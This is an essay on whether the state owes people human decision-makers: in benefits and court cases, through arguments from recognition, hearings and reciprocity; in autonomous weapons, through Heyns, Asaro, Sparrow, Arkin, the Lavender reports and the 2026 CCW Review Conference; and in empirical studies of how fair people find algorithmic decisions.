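*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) begins with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor rushes from one patient to the next and prescribes whatever he thinks best, without listening or explaining anything. The free doctor asks the patient and his friends about the illness, teaches the patient what he can, and prescribes nothing until the patient has agreed. Plato's speakers prefer the free doctor, partly because he treats illness better, but his patient also gets a hearing, an explanation and a say in the treatment.

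Tasioulas uses the contrast to criticise people who judge machines only by their results. The American law professor Eugene Volokh, for instance, would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas replies that a decision can conform to a legal rule without complying with it, because compliance requires the decision-maker to be guided by the rule. A man who pays the correct tax only because he happened to write the right number on the form has conformed to the tax law without complying with it.

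Tasioulas points out that people often have reasons to care how a decision is made as well as what it is. For example, people have reason to choose their own life partner, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. He thinks Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe this concern too narrowly in *Noise*, where they associate dignity with claimants who want to meet somebody with the power to bend the rules and with officials who don't want to feel like cogs. Tasioulas thinks the process also matters when an official simply follows a rule.

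His explanation is that the rule of law respects people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their own judgment. Clear, stable and public laws let people take the law into account when they reason this way. Tasioulas then asks whether a decision-maker needs rational autonomy itself in order to respect it fully in others. If so, a machine without it cannot give the postman everything the rule of law requires, because he is expected to accept the refusal for a reason and the machine does not itself act for reasons.

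In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, Tasioulas (2023) lists explainability, answerability and reciprocity as values that can be at stake in how a case is judged. He concludes that these values do not rule out AI judges in every context, but they show what might be lost by using them.

An agency can provide some of this answerability without a human decision-maker. If the postman writes back that the nearest office job is 40 miles away, somebody should have to explain whether this matters. A language model could reply to him, and the law could treat the reasons in its reply as the agency's own, so that a court would overturn the refusal if those reasons were bad. The agency would then answer for the reasons even if they had not produced the refusal, much as a company answers for what its employees sign.

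Reciprocity is harder for a machine to provide. When a caseworker tells the postman that the law does not cover him, she, like him, must follow the law even when she would rather do something else. Tasioulas says that the AI judges he has in mind lack rational autonomy, and that the more general AI described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell would lack it too, because it could pursue any goal people gave it. A machine that could question its goals and act on moral reasons might provide reciprocity even if it felt nothing. A human caseworker fails to provide it if she refuses the postman because her manager wants more refusals.

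### Someone who understands the loss

The refusal may mean that the postman has to leave the flat where he brought up his children. He might accept that the law is against him and still mind that nobody at the agency knew what it was taking away. Philosophers who write about recognition, the acknowledgement of someone as a person whose life matters, could defend his complaint like this:

1. If the state imposes a serious loss on someone, it owes them the attention of someone who can grasp what the loss means.
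2. A machine can't grasp this.
3. Therefore, the state wrongs people if it leaves such decisions to a machine alone.

This argument has a sensible scope, because it does not imply that an automated grant wrongs anyone. It also depends more on consciousness than the other arguments do. A language model can describe in detail what it is like to lose a home, and that description may affect its decision. If grasping a loss means drawing the right conclusions from it, the second premise may already be false. The premise is more plausible if grasping a loss requires some experience of caring about things and losing them. Shany reports that lawmakers' moral claims for a human decision-maker include the concern that algorithms lack empathy and replace people with their "data shadows".

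But an official who has always been healthy and well paid may have little idea what losing the benefit means. Another may understand it perfectly and enjoy refusing people, which is surely worse than having no human involved. So the postman needs someone who understands the loss and cares about it. A state can't order its officials to care, but it can give them time, a private room and a reason to pay attention to the person in front of them. A right to recognition could therefore at most be a right to conditions in which recognition might occur.

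It is also unclear why this person has to make the decision. A social worker could visit the postman, listen to him talk about the flat and help him find other support, while the program decides the claim. Someone would then have understood the loss. Yet employees whose manager dismisses them by email and sends a counsellor the next day usually feel that the manager should have told them in person. This suggests that recognition has to come from whoever imposes the loss. That could be the official responsible for the program, but with 4,000 refusals a year she could hardly meet everyone who is refused.

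Huq distrusts appeals to empathy. Replying to Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* (2018) criticises automated welfare systems, he argues that giving individual officials more room for compassion also gives them more room for prejudice. He adds that great social programmes such as Britain's National Health Service show that the state can make better decisions without immediate human contact. This is a good answer to anyone who expects empathy to improve decisions, but the recognition argument does not depend on whether the postman's decision would have been better.

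### Being heard and given reasons

English-speaking lawyers often say that everyone should have their day in court, even if it won't affect the result. On this view, people have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, and an automated decision wrongs them because a machine can't satisfy that interest.

Huq doubts that the law protects an interest in being heard for its own sake. American defendants have a constitutional right to a lawyer, and in most cases the lawyer speaks for them. Defendants may represent themselves, but only under strict rules that most of them don't know. Huq concludes that the law mainly protects the choice of a representative. This example supports his doubt less than he suggests, because a human judge still listens when someone else speaks for the defendant.

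He also doubts that human procedures give people much understanding. An untrained defendant may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm, and there is no real movement to simplify courts for its own sake. A claimant who wants to know how a complex program reached its result may get a better explanation from another program than from a human reviewer. In his view, this leaves only a wish to deal with a human, which he suspects our children will not share.

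Huq admits that he has no complete answer to the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance because they take part in its procedures as responsible equals. Huq is not persuaded that a legitimate state must involve each person in its deliberations. This seems to be a basic disagreement. Even if Allan is right that the postman must be able to take part, that leaves open whether he must do so before a human.

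The duty to give reasons raises similar problems. Huq points out that officials often give none. The U.S. Supreme Court refuses to hear most appeals without explanation, trial judges dismiss objections in a word, and legislatures pass laws without agreeing on what they mean. He argues that machine decisions rest on the reasons of the people who designed the program. But these are reasons for a policy. They may explain why the agency considers recent work important, but they can't address the warehouse worker's claim that she was too ill to keep working.

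Participation can also change results, as it did for Catherine Taylor, an American who was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq warns against building a system around such cases and would rather correct the data for everyone. He argues that people who were correctly flagged would appeal too, and reviewers could not easily tell the two groups apart. Wealth and education might be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. Where the law allows only a fixed list of facts to count, raising other facts cannot help a claimant.

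This leaves open whether a machine can hear someone. Suppose the agency offers the postman an interview with a language model before it decides. He says he can't sit for more than twenty minutes. The model asks what happens after that, requests his physiotherapist's notes, and either changes its draft or explains why the notes make no difference. If the purpose of a hearing is to let his words affect the result, he has had one, and it was better than five minutes with a referee who has already made up his mind. But the interview doesn't count if a hearing requires somebody to take in what he says, even if the model used his words well.

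In 2001 an American appeals court upheld a new trial for Calvin Burdine, a Texan on death row whose lawyer had repeatedly fallen asleep during his trial. Burdine did not have to prove that the verdict would otherwise have been different, because having an unconscious lawyer amounted to having none. The model the postman talked to is also unconscious, so a defender of human hearings might compare it to Burdine's lawyer. But the lawyer failed Burdine because he could not respond to the evidence, and the model responds to every sentence. The comparison therefore holds only if consciousness matters apart from what it enables a listener to do. It may, and people who describe their troubles usually do want someone to be there. Even so, it is much less certain that the state owes a claimant a conscious listener than that it owes him a chance to correct its mistakes.

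### A human right to a human decision-maker

Shany argues that the right to a human decision-maker is well on its way to becoming a universal human right. It would belong to everyone, nobody could lose it, and states would have to protect people from violations by companies as well as by officials. He acknowledges that this right is harder than other digital rights to derive from existing ones, such as privacy or due process, so it would have to be a new right.

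According to Shany, new human rights typically gain acceptance through moral claims, an analysis of costs and benefits, and broad political support. His evidence includes treaties outside the European Union. An African Union convention with such a right came into force in June 2023. By that December, Convention 108+, a Council of Europe data-protection treaty also open to other countries, had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed. Shany concedes that supporters of the right don't usually claim broad international political support, but he expects this to change. Courts seem more united in their caution. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, the Australian appeal judge Stern (2024) reports a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now.

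Convention 108+ gives people a right not to be subject to a significant automated decision made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is closer to a right to be heard than to a right to be judged by a human, so the postman's interview with the language model might satisfy it.

Most of the moral claims that Shany reports are also instrumental, concerning arbitrary decisions, discrimination and a lack of accountability. A human right can rest on such reasons, as the right to a lawyer largely does, so his case can succeed without an intrinsic argument. But it would be weaker if machines became less arbitrary and discriminatory than officials, and the right would then have to rest mainly on dignity and participation.

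### A less accurate human

Suppose that a new program refuses 20 of every 1,000 people who qualify for the benefit, and that the agency's caseworkers refuse 100. Out of every 1,000 people who don't qualify, the program approves 20 and the caseworkers approve 100. The agency tells all claimants these figures and lets them choose between the program and a caseworker.

The postman should choose a caseworker even if he doesn't care about dignity, because a caseworker would make him five times as likely to receive money he isn't entitled to. His choice therefore reveals very little about the value of a human decision. The warehouse worker is entitled to the benefit, so a caseworker would increase her risk of being wrongly refused from 2 to 10 percent. If she understands this and still wants a caseworker, she must value something other than the benefit. She might reasonably want to tell a person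 about her illness. Tasioulas's example of choosing a life partner doesn't quite support her, because people who choose their own partner keep control of their lives, whereas she would only be choosing who controls this part of hers.

The state may have good reasons to limit her choice, because caseworkers cost more than software and a free choice would attract people like the postman. American federal criminal trials offer a partial precedent. A defendant can give up the right to a jury and have a judge decide alone only if the prosecution and the court agree. A preference for one kind of decision-maker can therefore count without being decisive.

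Forcing a human on someone who wants the machine is harder to justify. If the agency banned the program to protect claimants' dignity, it would refuse 80 more of every 1,000 people who qualify. Many of those 80 would not have asked for this form of respect. States do sometimes protect people's dignity against their wishes. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on dwarf-throwing, an entertainment in which customers threw a man of short stature onto a mattress. The man, Manuel Wackenheim, fought the ban because it took away his living, and he said that dignity consisted in having a job. Even if the court was right, the claimant's case is different, because letting a program read her file does not make a spectacle of her.

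In criminal trials, more is at stake on both sides of the choice. If condemning someone requires a person, a defendant loses more by not having a human judge than a benefits claimant does. But if human judges make more mistakes than machines, some of the additional mistakes will put innocent people in prison. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez say that role reversal gives a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become superior in every utilitarian sense. Other considerations can still outweigh that reason. Many people might accept one more wrongful conviction in 10,000 trials so that citizens continue to judge one another, but very few would accept 800 more. Tasioulas also leaves open how to weigh the process against the result.

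For benefits, the agency could leave much of this weighing to the claimants, at least those who prefer the program. They would need to know how often the program and the caseworkers each wrongly refuse people, and an agency that has never measured its caseworkers' mistakes can't tell them.

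## Decisions to kill

If a benefits agency wrongly refuses a claimant, she can appeal, and the agency can pay what it owes her. Someone mistakenly killed by a weapon has no such remedy. A person can therefore consistently accept letting a program decide on benefits while insisting that a human make every decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

### How autonomous weapons differ from remotely operated ones

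The pilot of a remotely operated drone may be thousands of miles from her target, but she watches it on a screen and decides whether to fire. An autonomous weapon can attack without such a decision. As Anews explains, a human activates the weapon, which then uses its sensors and a stored description of its targets to select and attack one. The soldier who launched it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

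Even so, humans make a choice when they use such a weapon, and governments have had to work out how specific that choice must be. The chair of the United Nations (UN) expert talks gave his understanding in September 2026, according to an automated UN transcript. He said that a weapon's capabilities matter, rather than the purpose it was designed for. He also distinguished between officers who select a particular enemy formation and officers who specify only a category of targets, such as tanks, and let the weapon select which ones to attack.

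It is unclear whether anyone has used an autonomous weapon against people. As of August 2026, experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted humans (Al-Monitor, 2026). Activists say armed forces have already used drones that can strike independently (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Such claims are hard to check because a drone that fires by itself looks the same from the ground as one whose pilot fires.

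### Heyns and Asaro on the person killed

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013, when he was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He argued that a human must decide to use lethal force and, in doing so, take moral responsibility for each death. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and should therefore have no power of life and death over people. He considered this objection overriding because, if it was wrong in principle for a machine to decide whom to kill, no degree of technical competence could make it acceptable.

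Heyns later developed the argument in terms of dignity. He argued that a weapon that selects a person treats him as a mere target, a pattern in its data. The victim can't appeal to his attacker's humanity, and nobody considers whether there is an alternative to killing him. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), a Red Cross expert similarly objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

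George Orwell described the kind of moment Heyns wanted to preserve. While fighting in Spain in the 1930s, he had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers was plainly a fellow creature. The soldier was a lawful target, and an autonomous weapon that correctly identified him as such would have killed him.

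In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the American philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless it rests on a considered and informed human decision. He compared this with the law's demand for due process, under which judges and juries must interpret rules and ask whether they suit the case before applying them. Asaro thought that killing in war requires the same kind of human judgment, so people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to machines.

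An attack on a correctly identified enemy tank crew is not arbitrary in the ordinary sense, since it has a good military reason. Asaro therefore needs a sense in which a decision is arbitrary because of who made it. That is close to the claim that a verdict must come from a person, and is open to the same doubts. But the comparison with a trial also supports a more modest argument. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and people surrender in ways that nobody can list in advance. A machine that can't interpret an unfamiliar gesture will sometimes kill people whom the law protects.

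### Sparrow on responsibility

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft understands the situation and decides to kill them, without having malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat.

A court can try a human pilot for a war crime. Sparrow argued that if an autonomous aircraft did the same thing, nobody could justly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control what it does. The officer who launched it didn't choose its targets. Nor can anyone punish the aircraft, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible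 for the deaths in it. He thought the least we owe our enemies is to value their lives enough that someone must answer for taking them.

This is a responsibility gap, and the usual reply is that an officer who knowingly accepts the risk of a massacre is responsible for it. That reply is less satisfying in war than elsewhere because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and some require at least recklessness. An officer who was merely careless may therefore not be guilty of any war crime, although his state may owe compensation. Governments could narrow this gap by making it a crime to deploy a weapon without adequate testing, but the charge would still be different from murdering prisoners.

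Sparrow's example also depends on a fairly advanced machine. If the aircraft bombed the column because its software couldn't recognise a white flag, it would be easier to blame the people who approved it. Blame is hardest to assign when a weapon interprets the situation correctly but chooses badly, and such weapons are not the ones that most worry the Red Cross today.

### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on reasons

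*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, makes two arguments. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, which requires abilities such as moral imagination that robots can't have. The second is that even if a robot could make the same decisions as a good soldier, or better ones, it would not make them for the right reasons.

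To see why this might matter, suppose that a man joins the army because he hates the enemy's race. He obeys every order and kills only people the law allows him to kill, the same people a decent soldier would have killed. Still, there seems to be something wrong with sending him. A robot doesn't hate anyone, but it also doesn't act out of concern for justice or the lives at stake. Purves and his colleagues conclude that its decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect. Their conclusion allows other considerations to outweigh this deficiency, whereas Heyns's principle doesn't.

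The racist soldier may be a misleading comparison, because people are disturbed by his contempt for those he kills, and a robot has none. A guided missile would be a closer comparison, since it also acts for no reasons. People don't mind this in a missile, because they look to the reasons of whoever fired it. Purves and his colleagues therefore need to show that an autonomous weapon makes a decision that requires reasons beyond the officer's reasons for launching it. This seems plausible if she sends it to hunt across a province for a week, but much less so if she sends it against four tanks in a desert.

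### Doubts about dignity

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) thought that people appeal to dignity too freely in this debate. He doubted that autonomous weapons threaten it in a way that other weapons don't. A family whose house is bombed suffers just as much when a pilot releases the bomb, and civilians can live in terror under piloted aircraft too.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who studies the ethics of robots, accepted that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several senses, but found none that applies to them alone. She thought it a mistake for opponents to rely on dignity when they could also argue that the weapons would break the laws of war or make wars more likely. But these arguments depend on what the weapons do, so better technology or different tactics could answer them, whereas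 Heyns wanted an objection that no improvement could remove.

### Arkin on sparing civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks better technology may reverse the moral argument against letting machines kill. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related work, he argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is clear that someone is a threat. It also doesn't panic or take revenge. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the rules.

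Arkin had reason to doubt the conduct of human soldiers. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, about 10 percent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Surveys like this don't show that a robot would behave better, and Arkin presented that claim as a hypothesis for research. He has supported a moratorium until researchers can test it.

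Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), doubts that current systems understand context as people do. She sees an "incredibly high" risk that they will misidentify targets, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. A rule against attacking civilians is easy to program, but to follow it the machine must distinguish a man with a rocket launcher on his shoulder from one with a drainpipe.

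Suppose that Arkin is nevertheless right, and that in some operation soldiers would wrongly kill twenty civilians and robots only five. Heyns's principle would still rule out the robots, and fifteen more civilians would die so that humans could make the decisions. Those fifteen never agreed to this, and much of the benefit would go to enemy fighters, who would be killed by humans instead of machines. The principle is hard to defend if it leads to those extra deaths. But nobody has shown that it would, and robots that protected civilians in one war might make later wars easier to start.

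### Artillery and mines

Gunners who shell a trench don't know who is in it. If dignity requires that a human consider each person before killing him, shelling violated that requirement long before autonomous weapons existed. Opponents of these weapons could accept this and condemn most of modern warfare as well, or they could require only that a human consider each attack, including its place, time and likely victims.

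The gunners usually meet this weaker requirement, because a shell lands roughly where they aim it and doesn't search for another target. Some autonomous weapons can meet it too. An officer who sends one for ten minutes into a stretch of desert where she has seen only enemy tanks may know more about its likely victims than the gunners know about theirs. The moral difference then depends largely on how far and how long the weapon can search, and how well its user can predict what it will find.

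Mines fit the comparison better, since the victim sets off the explosion, perhaps years after anyone last thought about that spot. But most states have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, so the comparison helps opponents of autonomous weapons as much as their defenders. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That wording closely follows the treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine.

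The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. A defender would therefore answer only some of its concerns by arguing that states banned mines because mines can't tell a soldier from a child, which a good autonomous weapon might do.

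### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call on Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, many of them junior, and that the army then bombed many of the targets at home with their families. The officers' main check was that the target was a man. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target and that, as a human, he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

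Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) rightly distinguishes systems that help people find targets from weapons that attack without a human. Lavender was the first kind of system, and by the officers' account, a human in the loop approved every strike.

This approval could probably correct little. The officers knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about roughly one person in ten, a figure that the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) also cites. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. A reviewer who only confirms that a target is male can't tell whether he is a militant, so the check can catch only women selected by mistake.

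The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. According to the army, analysts must examine each target independently and establish that attacking it is lawful. These statements conflict with the officers' description of what Lavender did. They conflict less clearly with the officers' account of how carefully people reviewed its results, because an army can require an independent examination that its officers don't carry out. The army's records might settle the matter, but outsiders can't inspect them.

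If the officers are right, the procedure fails by Heyns's standard, because spending twenty seconds confirming a target's sex is hardly deliberation about whether he should die. It also fails by Asaro's, since the decision was neither considered nor well informed. Sparrow's objection has less force here. The approving officer may have done little more than confirm the system's choice, but the commanders who knew the error rate and accepted such brief checks can reasonably be held responsible. As for the objection from Purves and his colleagues, an officer who approves a killing because a name is on a list does have a reason, though the victim's family might not think it good enough.

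Speed alone doesn't make a decision to kill wrong. A soldier who sees a man aiming a rifle at her may have less than a second to decide, but she can see why she is shooting. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile. The men on Lavender's list were often asleep in their beds, so there was often time for a longer review. Reviewing 37,000 names at twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which fifty officers could have completed in just over three working weeks.

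The number of targets doesn't by itself show how well people reviewed them. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one target every minute and a half. If 200 analysts shared the work, each would have had almost five hours per target, but if only five did, each would have had about seven minutes.

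### The 2026 Review Conference

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. Since the 2010s, states have discussed further rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

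On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the group's statement that the law requires human control and judgment, but reported that Russia and the United States had weakened the text by insisting on removing references to ethical considerations and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable and explainable. According to IANS, the two countries also removed a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI. That provision would have applied to systems like Lavender, but a twenty-second review might have satisfied it unless it specified what a review involves.

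The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, then had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. It ended in Geneva early on 21 November without agreeing to do so. The parties instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Anews, the group's advice on the instrument's legal status is due in 2028, and a binding protocol to the CCW is one of the options.

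The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. An army is allowed to attack the bus during that time, but a weapon that has stored it as a target might strike after the bus has gone back to carrying civilians. This position is narrower than Heyns's, because it would let a machine select and destroy a tank with people inside.

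Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations, and most of the parties supported work towards a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Reports disagree about France and Germany. IBTimes UK lists them among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian, lists them among the opponents of a binding law.

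Russia led the resistance. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it later blocked formal negotiations. ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient. But diplomats saw a difference between them, according to Antena 3, because the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept.

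According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates say that the laws of war already require human judgment, that a fixed standard would handicap armies whose enemies ignore it, and that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does. They add that the right amount of human involvement varies. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less than a weapon that circles over a city in search of a target. They proposed the phrase "good faith human judgement and care" instead of "human control".

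It is reasonable to want different rules for missile defence and for attacks in a city. But an officer who sincerely trusts a target list might show good faith in twenty seconds, and it is unclear how much "care" would add. Insisting that commanders remain accountable also doesn't answer Sparrow, who asked whether blaming them would be fair. The words that survived in the experts' text may not settle much either, since Turkey recorded its understanding that they don't require constant, direct human control.

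### Whether the argument carries over to benefits and dismissals

Heyns's argument carries over least well, because it depends on the victim's death and on somebody's freedom to spare him. The benefits agency doesn't set out to harm the warehouse worker, and if she didn't qualify, a reviewer might have no authority to make an exception. A dismissal is somewhat closer, though the employee's life isn't at stake, because the employer deliberately takes something away and can usually relent out of compassion.

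Whether a mistake can be reversed depends partly on how an agency works. It can pay arrears to a claimant who wins her appeal, but it can't return the flat she lost while she waited, and Robodebt's victims included people who killed themselves. If an agency stops payments at once, more of its mistakes will be irreversible, as a mistaken killing is. If it keeps paying until somebody has heard the appeal, most of its mistakes remain reversible, and irreversibility becomes a much weaker reason for having a human approve every refusal.

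Asaro took his standard from the courts, so it applies to criminal trials at least as well as to war. Sparrow's demand that somebody answer for the harm also applies to benefits decisions, but it is easier to meet there because the agency and its files survive and a claimant can sue. An air strike may bury the evidence and kill the only witnesses. The argument about reasons covers any morally serious decision, including a refusal of benefits, but it could be outweighed if a program made far fewer mistakes than caseworkers.

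Some good reasons for involving a human in benefits decisions don't apply in war. A claimant can expect a hearing, an explanation and an appeal, but an enemy soldier can expect none of these even from a human attacker, who may lawfully kill him in his sleep for belonging to the opposing army. Someone could therefore accept an autonomous weapon that attacks tank crews and still want a person to read the warehouse worker's file.

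The argument from killing carries over best to the police, who may use lethal force only as a last resort. A suspect can drop his weapon or explain that it is a toy, and whoever is about to shoot him has to notice and understand this. A suspect killed by mistake can't appeal.

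## Whether people experience machine decisions as unfair or inhuman

People who object to machine decisions often point to how it feels to receive one. Researchers have tested this since about 2018, mostly by describing a decision to people and asking how fair it was. On average, people rate a machine's decision as less fair than a human's, but the difference varies widely, and in one large recent experiment most people chose the machine.

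### Early studies of aversion

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed hypothetical cases to 19 people in a small British city. In each case, a computer refused someone a loan, passed them over for promotion or froze their bank account. The title comes from a participant who complained that the computer had ignored a man's actual ability. Another thought it might be unfair to judge someone by comparing him with other people, and a third said there was "no sense of negotiation". One participant, however, approved of a loan refusal because the explanation told the applicant how much more income he would have needed.

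These interviews give a good idea of what people may dislike, but not of how many people dislike it or whether they would have liked a human decision better. In every case, a computer made the decision and the outcome was bad for the person concerned. The researchers also dropped a standard question about whether people could express their views and feelings, partly because the question seemed too specific to humans to ask about a computer.

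In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray compared reactions to human and machine decision-makers. In each of their first experiments, about 240 Americans and Canadians rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make a type of decision. Half rated the human and half the machine. For life-and-death decisions on the road, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole, a committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80. Both differences are about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

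Participants thought the parole computer had almost no capacity for feelings such as compassion or guilt, rating it 1.20 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the committee. They also thought it less able to think and plan. Bigman and Gray's analysis suggests that this perceived lack of a mind explains part of the aversion. However, the comparison was lopsided, because participants had little reason to think the computer was any good at parole decisions. The text described the committee as a group of legal experts, mental-health experts and representatives of the community, but said only that government agencies used the computer for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making".

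Later experiments removed some of this doubt by telling people how the decision turned out. When a decision to operate ended in a child's death, people still found it about 0.8 standard deviations less acceptable if a machine had made it rather than a doctor. The text had told them that the machine totally lacked compassion, which probably increased their aversion. The aversion persisted even when decisions turned out well, but it weakened when the machine only advised a human. Making the machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion, but making it seem more expert did when the text strongly emphasised its advantage.

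*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a larger one with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants considered personnel decisions less fair if an algorithm had made them, even when a human's decisions were identical. They thought that the algorithm counted what it could measure and ignored the context. For example, a saleswoman might worry that it would register her falling sales but not the weeks she spent training a new colleague. Her employer could answer this complaint by showing that the algorithm took the training into account, but that would not satisfy someone who objects to the algorithm's lack of feelings.

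### A hearing before a robot judge

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether a better procedure could make up for having a machine as the judge. Its 1,710 participants matched the American population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story in which John Smith, a 25-year-old, asked for a refund for a camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and lost.

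The experiment randomly varied three features of the story:

- **The judge.** Either a human or an algorithm decided, and the text described both as highly competent.
- **The hearing.** John either could or could not present his case in person. If the judge was an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.
- **The reasoning.** It was either as easy to follow as a flowchart or too complex to describe in simple terms.

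Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. This gap is much smaller than the aversion Bigman and Gray found, perhaps because these participants had read that the algorithm was good at the task. A hearing and easy-to-follow reasoning each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points.

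A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, measured the effect of a hearing more precisely. The estimated average ratings were:

| Judge | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

People evidently saw some value in a hearing before a machine. But a hearing helped the human judge at least as much, so the gap did not shrink when both judges held one. It shrank only when the algorithm held a hearing and the human did not, from 0.52 points to 0.29, a reduction of just under half. If the algorithm's reasoning was also easy to follow and the human's was not, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

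Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". Whether it works depends on what people would get from a human. If the benefits agency's caseworkers decide claims from paperwork and give obscure reasons, claimants might think a program that interviews them and explains its decisions is about as fair. They would probably still prefer a caseworker who did the same.

The researchers also examined why people considered the human fairer. In the second experiment, beliefs about the judge's accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about its thoroughness for 27 percent. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and whether John felt he could voice his arguments for only 2 percent. If these figures are right, much of the gap could disappear as people learn that machines are accurate. But participants rated the procedure's fairness before answering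 these questions, so some may have marked down the algorithm's accuracy because they already disliked it. The analysis also rests on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

### Stakes, winning and the alternative

The first experiment gave no clear evidence that people object more to machine decisions when the stakes are higher. The gap between fairness ratings for human and machine decisions was 0.35 points for a camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for a prison sentence, but the differences among these gaps could easily be due to chance. Participants even rated an algorithm's prison sentence as fairer (4.4) than a human arbitrator's refusal of a refund (3.6), though they may have had more sympathy for a disappointed customer than for an armed robber.

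Whether people see a machine's decision as fair may depend more on the kind of task than on the stakes. *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) found that people considered algorithms to be as fair as human managers at scheduling and assigning work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff.

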